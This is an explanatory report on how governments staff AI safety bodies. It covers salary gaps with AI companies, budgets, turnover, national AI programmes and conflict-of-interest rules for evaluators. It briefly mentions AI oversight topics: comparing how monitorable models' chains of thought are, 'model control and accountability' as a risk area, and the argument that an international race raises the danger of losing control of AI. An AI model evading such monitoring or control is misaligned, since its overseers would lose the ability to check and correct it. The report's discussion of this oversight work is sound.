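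| UK AISI technical staff, 2023 | £85,000–£135,000 | 0.9 times |
| UK AISI technical staff, 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | 1.0 times |
| Anthropic, alignment science | £260,000–£370,000 | 2.6 times |
| OpenAI, some software and infrastructure roles | up to nearly £450,000 | 3.1 times |
| Anthropic, science of scaling | £260,000–£630,000 | 4.3 times |

For most recruits, the starting salary matters more than the maximum. Someone hired to the transparency team at £90,000 would earn £170,000 a year less than the minimum for Anthropic's alignment post. Over two years the difference is £340,000 before tax, not counting the shares Anthropic also offers.

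The pay gap for safety work seems to have grown quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic was advertising the alignment post at £250,000 to £270,000. The top of the range later rose by £100,000, which is more than the institute pays a Level 4 researcher in a year. These are advertised salaries, so the actual gap may be smaller or larger for any one recruit.

Recruits who accept lower pay in government may make up some of the difference later. Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter at Trident Search, told The Stack that people who gain security clearance in government become more valuable to companies and can earn more on later projects. This makes government posts more attractive, but it also makes it easier for companies to poach the staff.

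### What the institute offers instead

The Model Transparency team can read the reasoning traces of several companies' models. It planned to use them to compare how easily people can monitor each model's chain of thought, the question behind Korbak's dispute with OpenAI. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic could not ordinarily make that comparison, because companies do not routinely share their models' full reasoning with rivals.

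Staff may also review a company's risk assessment or safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) before the company decides whether to release a model. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's model Mythos for safety testing, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. This access depends on the companies and, increasingly, on the American government.

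Even with this access, the institute does not learn how companies train the leading models. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so a recruit who wants to publish may be unable to discuss her most important result publicly.

Some people are attracted by who their employer would be. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Joseph Bloom, who leads the transparency team, lists public-interest incentives among the institute's advantages. He notes that the institute is not an AI company and that members of a government team cannot have significant conflicts of interest. He also describes pressure from above to do very careful work, probably because a wrong claim would have serious consequences for an official body.

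The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". It did not say how many, and a package that includes shares is hard to value. But the phrase fits the advertised terms of the jobs. In June 2024 DSIT, then the institute's parent department, offered a fixed term or secondment of 18 to 24 months in its advert *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024). The advertised minimum was 24 months for the cyber security job and 12 months for research directors.

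Someone who gives up £340,000 for two years makes a large but limited sacrifice. She could lose far more if a company's shares rose sharply during those years, as Anthropic's did after 2024.

### Staff numbers and the budget

UK AISI had a technical team of about 100 by August 2025 and now counts more than 100 people on it. In May 2026, The New York Times put the institute's total staff at "roughly 100 employees". That figure is probably a rounded count of the technical team, because the institute also employs policy, operations and civil service staff.

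Press reports of its budget range from £66 million to £360 million, mostly because they cover different periods. Mint's *AI oversight* gives an annual budget of about £66 million and says the government provided £240 million in 2025. At £66 million a year, that sum would last just over three and a half years, so it is very probably a multi-year settlement that already includes the annual budget.

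The New York Times reported £360 million of government backing in May 2026, which looks like a running total since 2023. The government gave the original taskforce £100 million. Adding the £240 million brings the total to £340 million, leaving £20 million unexplained. The £360 million is not the sum of the £240 million and October's £120 million, because the newspaper published its figure five months before the government announced the new money.

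The government announced the additional £120 million on 24 October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). If none of it overlaps with the earlier £360 million, total backing since 2023 is about £480 million. Neither report gives the period the money covers. Spread evenly over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent, to £106 million.

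On these figures, a shortage of money explains at most part of the pay ceiling. If all 100 technical staff earned £145,000, their pay would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions, or about 22 per cent of a £66 million budget. Raising everyone to £370,000, the top salary for Anthropic's alignment post, would cost another £22.5 million a year. The October money could cover that for five years, but would leave little for computing power or new staff. Ministers would also have to defend paying young researchers several times what most senior officials earn.

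The extra money had not led to a visible round of technical hiring by late November, when the institute's careers page listed no open technical roles. The institute may simply have filled its existing posts and still been planning new ones. It will also have to compete with two new government bodies for some of the same specialists. The Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, to investigate AI agents that go wrong, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab.

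In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to abolish DSIT, the institute's parent department, and move DSIT's work to a larger one. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said such a reorganisation would take 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of advanced AI models, according to Computer Weekly. He asked for assurances that the institute could keep its momentum. There is no public evidence yet that the institute has lost any recruits because of the change.

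### Who has joined and who has left

Two of UK AISI's best-known leaders, Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, had worked at AI companies. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023, joined the institute as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. The transparency team's job advert mentions colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so the institute has also hired less senior people from companies.

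Several early leaders have since left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced Oliver Ilott as head (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By late November 2026, the institute's website described both Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former staff.

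In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving called the institute his favourite job to date and said he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He also said he would keep advising the institute. He did not leave for a company, and according to 80,000 Hours he is now co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence.

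Korbak is the clearest case of a researcher who went from the institute to an AI company. He co-led a paper on chains of thought while he was at the institute. Jasmine Wang co-authored that paper, but this alone does not show that she had worked at the institute too.

One confirmed move to a company is very weak evidence of how often people leave. UK AISI does not appear to have published a turnover rate. Government departments usually report turnover for their whole staff, and that figure would not show the rate among a hundred specialists.

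The contracts give a rough idea of how many staff the institute must replace. If 100 technical staff each stayed for two years, it would have to replace 50 a year to stay the same size, or 25 a year if they stayed for four. Each replacement may have to pass six stages of selection, and some must also wait for vetting. Longer stays would therefore help the institute as much as a considerable increase in recruitment, and would also preserve knowledge of earlier models and tests.

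### Federal pay limits and CAISI's budget

The New York Times expected CAISI to receive about $10 million in 2026. UK AISI's £66 million is nearly nine times as much, about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used.

US federal law capped most white-collar government salaries at $195,200 in 2025, including the supplement for expensive cities. Recruitment bonuses can add up to a quarter of basic pay for each year of agreed service, but another cap generally limited total pay in 2025 to $250,600. The salary cap is almost exactly equal to UK AISI's £145,000. The $555,000 OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness was about 2.8 times the American cap, so government researchers in both countries face a similar pay gap.

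CAISI is more severely limited in size. If it spent its whole $10 million on salaries at the cap, it could employ about 51 people, with nothing left for benefits, computing power or equipment. It can hire more people at lower salaries or draw on colleagues elsewhere in the Commerce Department, but it is far less able than UK AISI to offer specialists a well-equipped research team in place of high pay.

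American hiring rules also exclude many specialists, because the AI field employs people from many countries and federal agencies can usually appoint only US citizens and nationals to permanent civil service posts. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and eligible nonprofits, and those staff may keep their existing pay, but the main programme for this does not cover employees of for-profit companies. CAISI has also lost people through political removals and resignations, which higher pay would not have prevented.

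### The EU AI Office's contract posts

The European Union's AI Office recruits on different terms because it is part of the European Commission. It also has more authority than UK AISI and CAISI, which can only test models and report what they find. The AI Office supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

In 2024 the office began recruiting technology specialists as contract agents, fixed-term staff who can normally work in such posts for no more than six years in total. Candidates generally have to be citizens of an EU country, which rules out most American and British specialists. Basic pay for graduate-level contract agents starts at roughly €4,000 a month, while UK AISI's lowest technical salary is £65,000 a year, or more than £5,400 a month.

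The European offer is better than the comparison makes it look. Contract agents pay a relatively low EU tax on their salary instead of national income tax, and those who move to Brussels from abroad usually receive an expatriation allowance of 16 per cent. Even so, the pay is far below what an AI company offers. The office can tell candidates that their analysis may lead to an order or a fine, but many of the people best able to do this analysis are ineligible, already well paid, or both.

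### Irving's case for government over a company

While still new to the job, Irving explained why he had moved. In eight years in industry, he had seen slow progress on alignment and very fast progress on capabilities. He said in TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* that companies could not easily put safety ahead of commercial pressure even if they wanted to. He concluded that society needed time to solve the technical problems, and that governments could help companies coordinate so that none had to slow down alone.

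Irving's argument for taking a government post himself, in *Why I joined AISI*, was narrower. He wrote that all safety work had too few people, but that technical work close to policy had even fewer, especially senior researchers, so one more of them would achieve more in government than at a company. He wanted more people to do the same, but not everyone. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice.

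The argument depends on who would otherwise fill the post. Suppose a senior researcher would do 10 units of useful work a year in either place. The company has strong applicants, and its second choice would do 9. The institute has fewer strong applicants because it pays less, and its second choice would do 5. She therefore adds one unit by joining the company and five by joining the institute. The company post would be the better choice only if each unit of work there did more than five times as much good as a unit at the institute.

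Critics can reply that it may, because a senior person at a company can see a model in training and argue against its release before anyone outside knows it exists. The institute cannot delay the release, and its access depends on the company's cooperation. Irving's argument is also much weaker when the company has no competent safety lead yet.

Irving's experience provides some evidence of influence. Within days of arriving, he was checking the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. He also says the institute's technical work has informed important policy decisions, although much of this happened in private and outsiders cannot check it. He acknowledges that opportunities for government action seemed to shrink for a time before expanding again. Someone who joined during that time might reasonably have concluded that she would have done more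 at a company.

Irving thought safety research at companies both made AI safer and sped up AI development. He believed the benefits often outweighed the harm, but he found the tradeoff uncomfortable day to day. A researcher who thinks faster progress is good, or that her work would not affect its speed, does not have this reason to leave a company.

When he left DeepMind, he thought that advising on policy meant giving up most technical safety research, because companies had the models and computing power. In 2026 he called that view "a bad take". He now thinks companies' safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because they concentrate on what only they can do and partly because of groupthink. Independent researchers may find approaches that those teams neglect.

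This extends Irving's argument to nonprofits, including the one he has since started. He accepts that some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most advanced models. If the methods that eventually work need that access, a company will have been the better place to look for them. Irving doubts that anyone can be confident yet that they will need it, and he has described his own alignment plans as a portfolio of bets, none very likely to succeed alone.

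In both essays he also invited readers to apply for jobs, and he wrote the second partly to find his successor. That is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for the institute, but not the argument about scarcity. Low pay makes that argument more plausible, because if few senior researchers will accept £145,000, each one who does is harder to replace.

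## How governments staff national and military AI programmes

UK AISI recruits people to look for dangers in AI systems. Governments also want AI specialists for programmes meant to increase national power, such as military software, state-funded science and support for domestic companies. Government salaries are no more competitive for these jobs than for safety work, so governments often borrow experts, hire them for short periods or pay a company for its experts' work.

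| Method | Who pays | Who directs the work | How long it lasts | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Government | The agency | Open-ended | Pay close to a company's |
| Technology corps | Government | The agency | Usually up to two years | Long experience of one system |
| Secondment | Often the home employer | The host agency | Months to a few years | Independence from the home employer |
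| Part-time military commission | Armed forces | Commanders | Days or weeks each year | Sustained technical work |
| Advisory council | Mostly the members' employers | The members, on questions from government | Occasional meetings | People to carry out the advice |
| Contract with a company | Government | The company, within agreed terms | The contract's term | Officials able to judge the work |
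| Limits on travel or employment | The existing employer | The existing employer | As long as the state enforces them | New experts, or willing ones |

Governments could use any of these methods to bring in safety staff, but the programmes below have mostly used them for other work. Public documents may miss some safety jobs, since an engineer who tests whether a military system is reliable may not have "safety" in her job title.

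### Direct hiring and the Tech Force

The US government lost much of its in-house technical staff in 2025. In March it closed 18F, a team that built software for federal agencies, and that spring nearly everyone at the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service resigned. In December the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, announced a replacement of sorts called the US Tech Force. OPM planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

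Agencies pay the recruits and direct their work. Companies including Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to support the programme and to consider its members for jobs afterwards. They could also nominate experienced managers, who would take leave and join the government for a fixed period. The salary is good for someone a few years out of university, but a senior AI researcher would take a large pay cut. Even if the programme fills every place, it would have to replace about 500 people a year to stay the same size, and the companies would know first-hand which people to hire away.

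OPM advertised for skills such as software engineering, data science, AI and cybersecurity, and did not announce a separate intake for AI safety. At the advertised salaries, 1,000 recruits would cost $150 million to $200 million a year, or 15 to 20 times the $10 million CAISI expected for 2026. If OPM assigned one recruit in 20 to safety testing, that would be 50 people, about as many as CAISI could afford at the federal salary cap.

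### Borrowed staff and part-time officers

Secondment largely removes the pay problem. Under a Defense Department exchange programme, a company employee can work at the Pentagon for three months to two years, with possible extensions, while the company continues to pay her. A safety researcher could take part, but her income would still depend on the company. A testing institute could therefore hardly ask her to judge the company's models, and conflict-of-interest rules would limit her other work.

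In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military, and Andrew Bosworth had the same job at Meta. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer. Bob McGrew, previously OpenAI's chief research officer, was advising Thinking Machines Lab. The Army named their unit Detachment 201 and expected each man to serve about 120 hours a year.

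None of the four officers worked in AI safety. Together they would work 480 hours a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. If all those hours counted as ordinary reserve drills, each officer would earn about a month's basic pay for his rank, or less than $7,000 a year. The Army gets advice from people it could not otherwise afford to hire, but three weeks a year is too little time for any of them to build or test a complex system.

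### Contracts, Maven and the Genesis Mission

By contracting with AI companies, a government can use experts who keep their company salaries and shares. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or 20 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

The companies' employees may also object to military work on moral grounds. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. Managers may also set conditions on how governments use their products. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

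The Pentagon still needs its own experts to supervise contractors. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, now the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence, but a Pentagon office oversees it. That office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website no longer named anyone except its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy.

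An unnamed source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's programme director, and suggested that several other senior jobs were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople did not confirm who held Solsbury's post. If the source is right, she left within about four months of the Pentagon announcing her appointment in August. An outsider could not count the office's safety posts from its website, and anyone worried about how the military uses Maven would not know which official to approach.

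The Genesis Mission uses both contracts and an existing public workforce. In an executive order of 24 November 2025, Trump told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reported that 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, sent representatives to the mission's first official meeting on 18 December.

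The department has an unusual advantage in hiring because contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories. Most of the scientists are therefore not civil servants, and the ordinary federal salary cap does not apply to them. The department pays for the laboratories and sets the programme's goals, and the companies direct their own staff. The order has no end date, but the work depends on annual funding from Congress and on companies finding it worthwhile.

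The Genesis order aims to build research capability. It contains security and vetting requirements but does not create an AI safety team. The laboratories still have safety expertise that AI companies cannot easily hire. The people who know most about nuclear weapons already work for the government or its contractors, so companies need government experts in this field. In 2025, for example, the department's nuclear security agency helped Anthropic develop a filter that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones.

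### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The White House had recently lost several of its AI advisers. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that David Sacks had stepped back from daily work and that Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. A senior adviser to the national cyber director was also leaving, which Axios said would further deplete the administration's technical expertise.

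Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, drawing on media reports of its charter, names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of OPM

It also lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of these nine people has worked as an AI safety researcher. According to the biographies in Mint, all four leaders have law degrees, and Michael and Kupor spent much of their careers in technology business and venture capital.

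The leaders' backgrounds matter less if the Force can rely on specialists elsewhere. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it adopted its charter and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess AI risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Sacks joined the council when he left his White House job, so he is now connected to both the group that requested the assessment and the one that will write it.

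The Force's report is due 120 days after the charter's adoption, or about 12 February 2027. Clayton has said it will assess risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so any action would have to come from Congress or from agencies with their own legal powers.

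Kupor is the member best placed to find staff, because OPM oversees federal hiring and runs the Tech Force. His public comments on the task force have been about companies rather than staffing. In an interview on 12 October he said the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their safety work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* also reports his suggestion that independent auditors could present findings to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance. Officials would need technical help to check compliance, but Kupor has not publicly assigned any Tech Force recruits to that work.

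By early December the Force had published accounts of its meetings but no report, and it does not appear to have announced any hires. It did persuade companies to take on safety staff. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six signatories of the White House's voluntary AI accord met members of the Force on 3 December and agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety.

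That gave them only four weeks, so companies with safety teams will probably give the new duties to existing staff. Anyone they hire will come from the same small group of specialists that UK AISI, CAISI and METR need.

The Justice Department set up a task force in October to coordinate AI-related prosecutions and civil cases. It took over the staff and open matters of an AI task force created in January, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Eight parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division, each send a representative. The new task force has not announced any jobs testing AI models.

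### Britain's sovereign AI effort

British ministers use "sovereign AI" to mean having companies, computing power and expertise in Britain that the country can rely on. In June 2025 the government gave its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, a little over twice the £240 million it provided for UK AISI that year. James Wise, a venture capitalist, chairs the unit.

The unit mainly supports companies and research projects, so most of the specialists it pays for do not become civil servants. The companies choose whom to hire and what to work on, and can offer shares. This arrangement avoids the pay ceiling that limits UK AISI, but a founder can later sell to a foreign buyer or move abroad. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 put Britain's best-known AI company under American ownership, though many of its researchers stayed in London.

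In January 2025 the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended a headhunting team as capable as those of the leading AI companies, to bring a small number of exceptional people to the country. That June ministers announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund to pay relocation and research costs over five years. Universities and research institutes employ the recruits, who work in several scientific fields, so the £54 million does not measure spending on AI experts.

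Britain has also let a company pay for engineers to work for the government. Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, $1 million for year-long fellowships in which engineers build open-source AI tools for the government. Ministers get engineers at little cost, and Meta, which makes open models, gains users and goodwill for such models.

None of these schemes is mainly for safety staff. Britain has kept safety recruitment largely at UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff. This makes its safety staff much easier to count than America's, and protects their posts from managers who would rather use them to build products. It may also mean that nobody with safety expertise is present when the government decides which company to fund.

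### China's talent programmes and travel limits

China has spent decades trying to bring scientists home. Its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered recruits bonuses, research money and help with housing. The state funded these incentives, but a university or company usually employed the recruits and directed their work. Some recruits could keep a foreign job and spend only a few months a year in China.

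American prosecutors began investigating scientists who had hidden such arrangements, and China stopped publicising the plan. Reuters reported in 2023, relying partly on unnamed sources, that a less visible successor called Qiming was recruiting in fields including semiconductors and offering signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000).

In 2023, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied China's Thousand Talents scheme for young scientists, which used money to bring researchers back from abroad. They found that recruits were strong but usually below the top tier before they returned. After returning, the recruits published more as lead scientists than comparable colleagues who stayed abroad, mostly because they had more funding and larger teams. Independence and resources might also partly compensate an American expert for leaving a better-known employer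 to join a government.

China now depends less on AI researchers returning from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than half had studied and worked only in China. The government's concern with such researchers is to stop them leaving.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers could reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. Other reports, also based on unnamed sources, said that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while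 it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. China later blocked the sale.

It is unclear from these reports how many researchers face restrictions, or whether China has a general rule. The Manus case involved a regulatory review, while the earlier accounts describe advice or an employer's policy. A travel limit keeps knowledge in the country at almost no cost to the state, but it can discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home, because a recruit may hesitate to accept a large bonus if she might later lose her passport.

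The United States also restricts where some experts can work. In October 2022 it barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting certain advanced chip production in China without a licence, and some left their jobs at Chinese companies within days. The rule applied to specified work, and people remained free to travel or resign.

China's recruitment schemes are mainly for AI capability work, and there appears to be no public programme of comparable size for AI safety staff. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, brings together existing universities and research institutes and serves as China's counterpart to foreign testing institutes. Travel limits could cut its researchers off from foreign colleagues. Meetings in China, such as an international dialogue on AI safety held in Shanghai in July 2025, help maintain contact, but informal conversations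 about unpublished results are harder to replace.

### The proposal for a single national project

Some people want the United States to bring its most advanced AI development into one government-led project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former Superalignment researcher, predicted in a series of essays in June 2024 that the government would eventually do so, and argued that it should. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The Genesis order compares its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, but leaves the companies independent and competing.

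A central project could help safety staff by removing domestic competition, which now gives companies reason to shorten tests because a rival may release first. A government could also require a fixed share of computing power for safety and check that the team received it, unlike with OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge. Researchers from different companies could compare unreleased models freely inside one secure organisation. They would also no longer own shares that might fall in value when they found a serious fault.

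These gains depend on the government's priorities. Officials who see the project as a race with China may treat a delay as a company would. Clayton said of AI that "the risk of not being first is high", and Kupor has warned that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between countries would increase the danger of losing control of AI, partly because each side would have reason to neglect safety.

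Security clearance requirements would probably exclude many capable people. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 took their first degree in the United States, while 38 per cent took theirs in China. A first degree is an imperfect guide to citizenship, and nobody has published a similar breakdown for safety staff. The government can make exceptions, as it did for Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the Manhattan Project while still a Polish citizen.

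Managers could also silence a critic by withdrawing her clearance, because an employee who loses her clearance loses access to the work and usually her job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court sharply limited outside review of the reasons for denying a clearance. Federal law forbids officials to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, but appeals stay largely inside the executive branch, whereas a researcher dismissed by OpenAI can take her case to an ordinary court.

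*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a fictional AI company where the government is tightening security. Managers sideline or dismiss employees sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they will become whistleblowers. The scenario is fiction, not evidence that a real project would do the same, but the motive is plausible after a leak inquiry like OpenAI's.

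Secrecy would weaken internal criticism even if managers tolerated it. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using atomic bombs on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. They sent it through official channels, but President Truman never saw it, and the army then classified it. By contrast, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could publish their letter when they chose.

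Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He could return to academic physics in Britain, but a safety researcher who left a project that controlled all the most advanced models would have nowhere else to study them. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he could criticise the company publicly and continue his research at Anthropic.

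A researcher's threat to resign would therefore be weaker, although the project would still struggle to replace her. In 2024, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar assessed the case for a single Western project. They thought it would concentrate power dangerously, but were uncertain how it would affect racing and security. The loss of rival employers is part of that concentration, and is easier to predict than whether officials would use their control to give safety work more time.

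Congress could reduce the harm by giving cleared staff a protected way to report concerns to a committee with its own technical advisers. It could also require the project to fund independent researchers and give them access to its models. Both measures would need safety specialists who could obtain clearances but did not want to work for the project, and few people are likely to meet both conditions.

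## Conflicts of interest between companies, governments and outside evaluators

A researcher who moves from an AI company to a testing institute may have to evaluate a company whose shares she still owns. An official with no shares may be lenient toward a company because she hopes to join or rejoin it. Other technical regulators face the same problems, but these conflicts are harder to avoid in AI safety because the field is small and a few companies offer most of the well-paid jobs.

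### American rules on holding shares

The main rule for federal employees is a criminal statute, Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. It forbids an official to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that she knows will directly and predictably affect her finances. The interests of her spouse and minor children count as her own, as do those of any organisation that has agreed to employ her or is negotiating to do so. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison.

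A test of one company's model is a particular matter. A technical standard that applies to only a few AI companies would probably be one too, but a policy on education or energy that mentioned AI in passing would not.

An official whose shares create a conflict normally sells them or recuses herself, which means doing no work on the matter. Her agency can also grant a written waiver if it decides her interest is too small to affect her work. Regulations exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the matter. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, that was about 154 shares. There is no such exemption for shares in a private company such as OpenAI.

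Officials have wide discretion over conflict-of-interest waivers. In 2025 White House lawyers gave David Sacks a waiver to work on AI policy while keeping some technology investments. The following year the administration removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director over his ties to Anthropic, within days of his appointment.

An official who has to sell assets that pose a conflict of interest can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which defers capital gains tax. She must get the certificate before she sells, then put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. She pays the deferred tax when she sells those investments. The certificate is for people already in government, so a recruit who sells her assets before her first day can't defer the tax.

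### What a recruit would have to give up

Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples has spent 30 months at a private AI company. Her shares are worth $960,000, of which $600,000 has vested. CAISI offers her a job testing that company's models.

She forfeits her $360,000 in unvested shares when she resigns. If the company let them keep vesting, she would still have a financial stake in its success, and a separate law forbids outsiders to supplement a federal salary. If the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 because she was leaving for government, she would normally be barred from working on matters involving the company for two years.

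She can legally keep her $600,000 in vested shares, but then she cannot do the job. A waiver would be hard to justify for a holding worth about three times the 2026 federal salary cap of $197,200. She needs to sell, but a private company may restrict when and to whom she sells. If the company's next share sale let her sell only 20 per cent, as Anthropic's did in 2025, she would raise $120,000 and still hold $480,000 in shares.

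If she manages to sell everything, and the shares cost her $100,000, her gain is $500,000. At an illustrative tax rate of 20 per cent, the certificate would defer $100,000 of tax.

Even if she sells, for a year after she leaves the company an impartiality rule normally bars her from working on matters in which the company is a party. Her agency can let her take part if it decides that its need for her outweighs the doubts about her neutrality.

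| Task | While she holds the shares | Shares sold, first year after leaving | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing her former employer's model | No | Only with the agency's permission | Yes |
| Testing a close rival's model | Not if the result would directly affect her former employer | Yes | Yes |
| Writing a standard for a few AI companies | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| General research on detecting deception | Usually yes | Yes | Yes |

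Without that permission, someone on a two-year term would spend half of it unable to do the work CAISI hired her for. Anthropic's shares trade publicly, but the staged limits on sales also cover former employees, so a recruit from the company could not have sold most of her shares by early December 2026.

The British system relies more on managers' judgement. Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and their department decides whether they must sell shares or avoid certain work. Breaches are normally a disciplinary matter. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce that became UK AISI, had put money into Anthropic. He agreed to give up his personal holdings in Anthropic and other companies building similar models.

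None of these rules deals well with an evaluator's hope of a future job at a company. An American tester must recuse herself from a company's cases once she applies for a job there, but she can spend years intending to apply without breaking any rule. In 2024, staff at CAISI's parent institute reportedly objected to the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, because of his outlook and connections, which selling shares would not change.

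### Limits after leaving office

Federal law lets a tester leave CAISI and immediately join a company whose model she tested, but it restricts her contact with the government on the company's behalf. She may never try to influence officials about a specific matter she worked on, such as an agreement to test that company's model. For two years, the ban also covers specific matters that were under her responsibility in her last year, even if she did not work on them. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year, but most researchers on the ordinary federal scale earn too little basic pay to count as senior. She can still privately advise her new employer about almost anything that is not confidential.

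Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, senior civil servants need approval before they accept outside work. More junior staff need it in certain cases, for example if they have had official dealings with the new employer or seen its competitors' sensitive information. Much of UK AISI's testing staff fits that description. The department can approve the move, forbid lobbying for a time or impose a waiting period. The rules normally apply for two years to the highest grades and one year to others, and they have little legal force.

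### Officials who joined companies

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models before release. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic to lead its Beneficial Deployments team, which helps organisations in fields such as education and health use Anthropic's models. No special conditions on her move appear to be public. The general law on former officials would stop her from representing Anthropic to the government over the 2024 agreement, but would not stop her from telling colleagues how the institute's staff tend to think. Her job is not in testing or lobbying, so the conflict is milder than her move from the institute to Anthropic might suggest.

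Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, also joined Anthropic, as head of national security policy. His old and new jobs are much more alike than Kelly's are.

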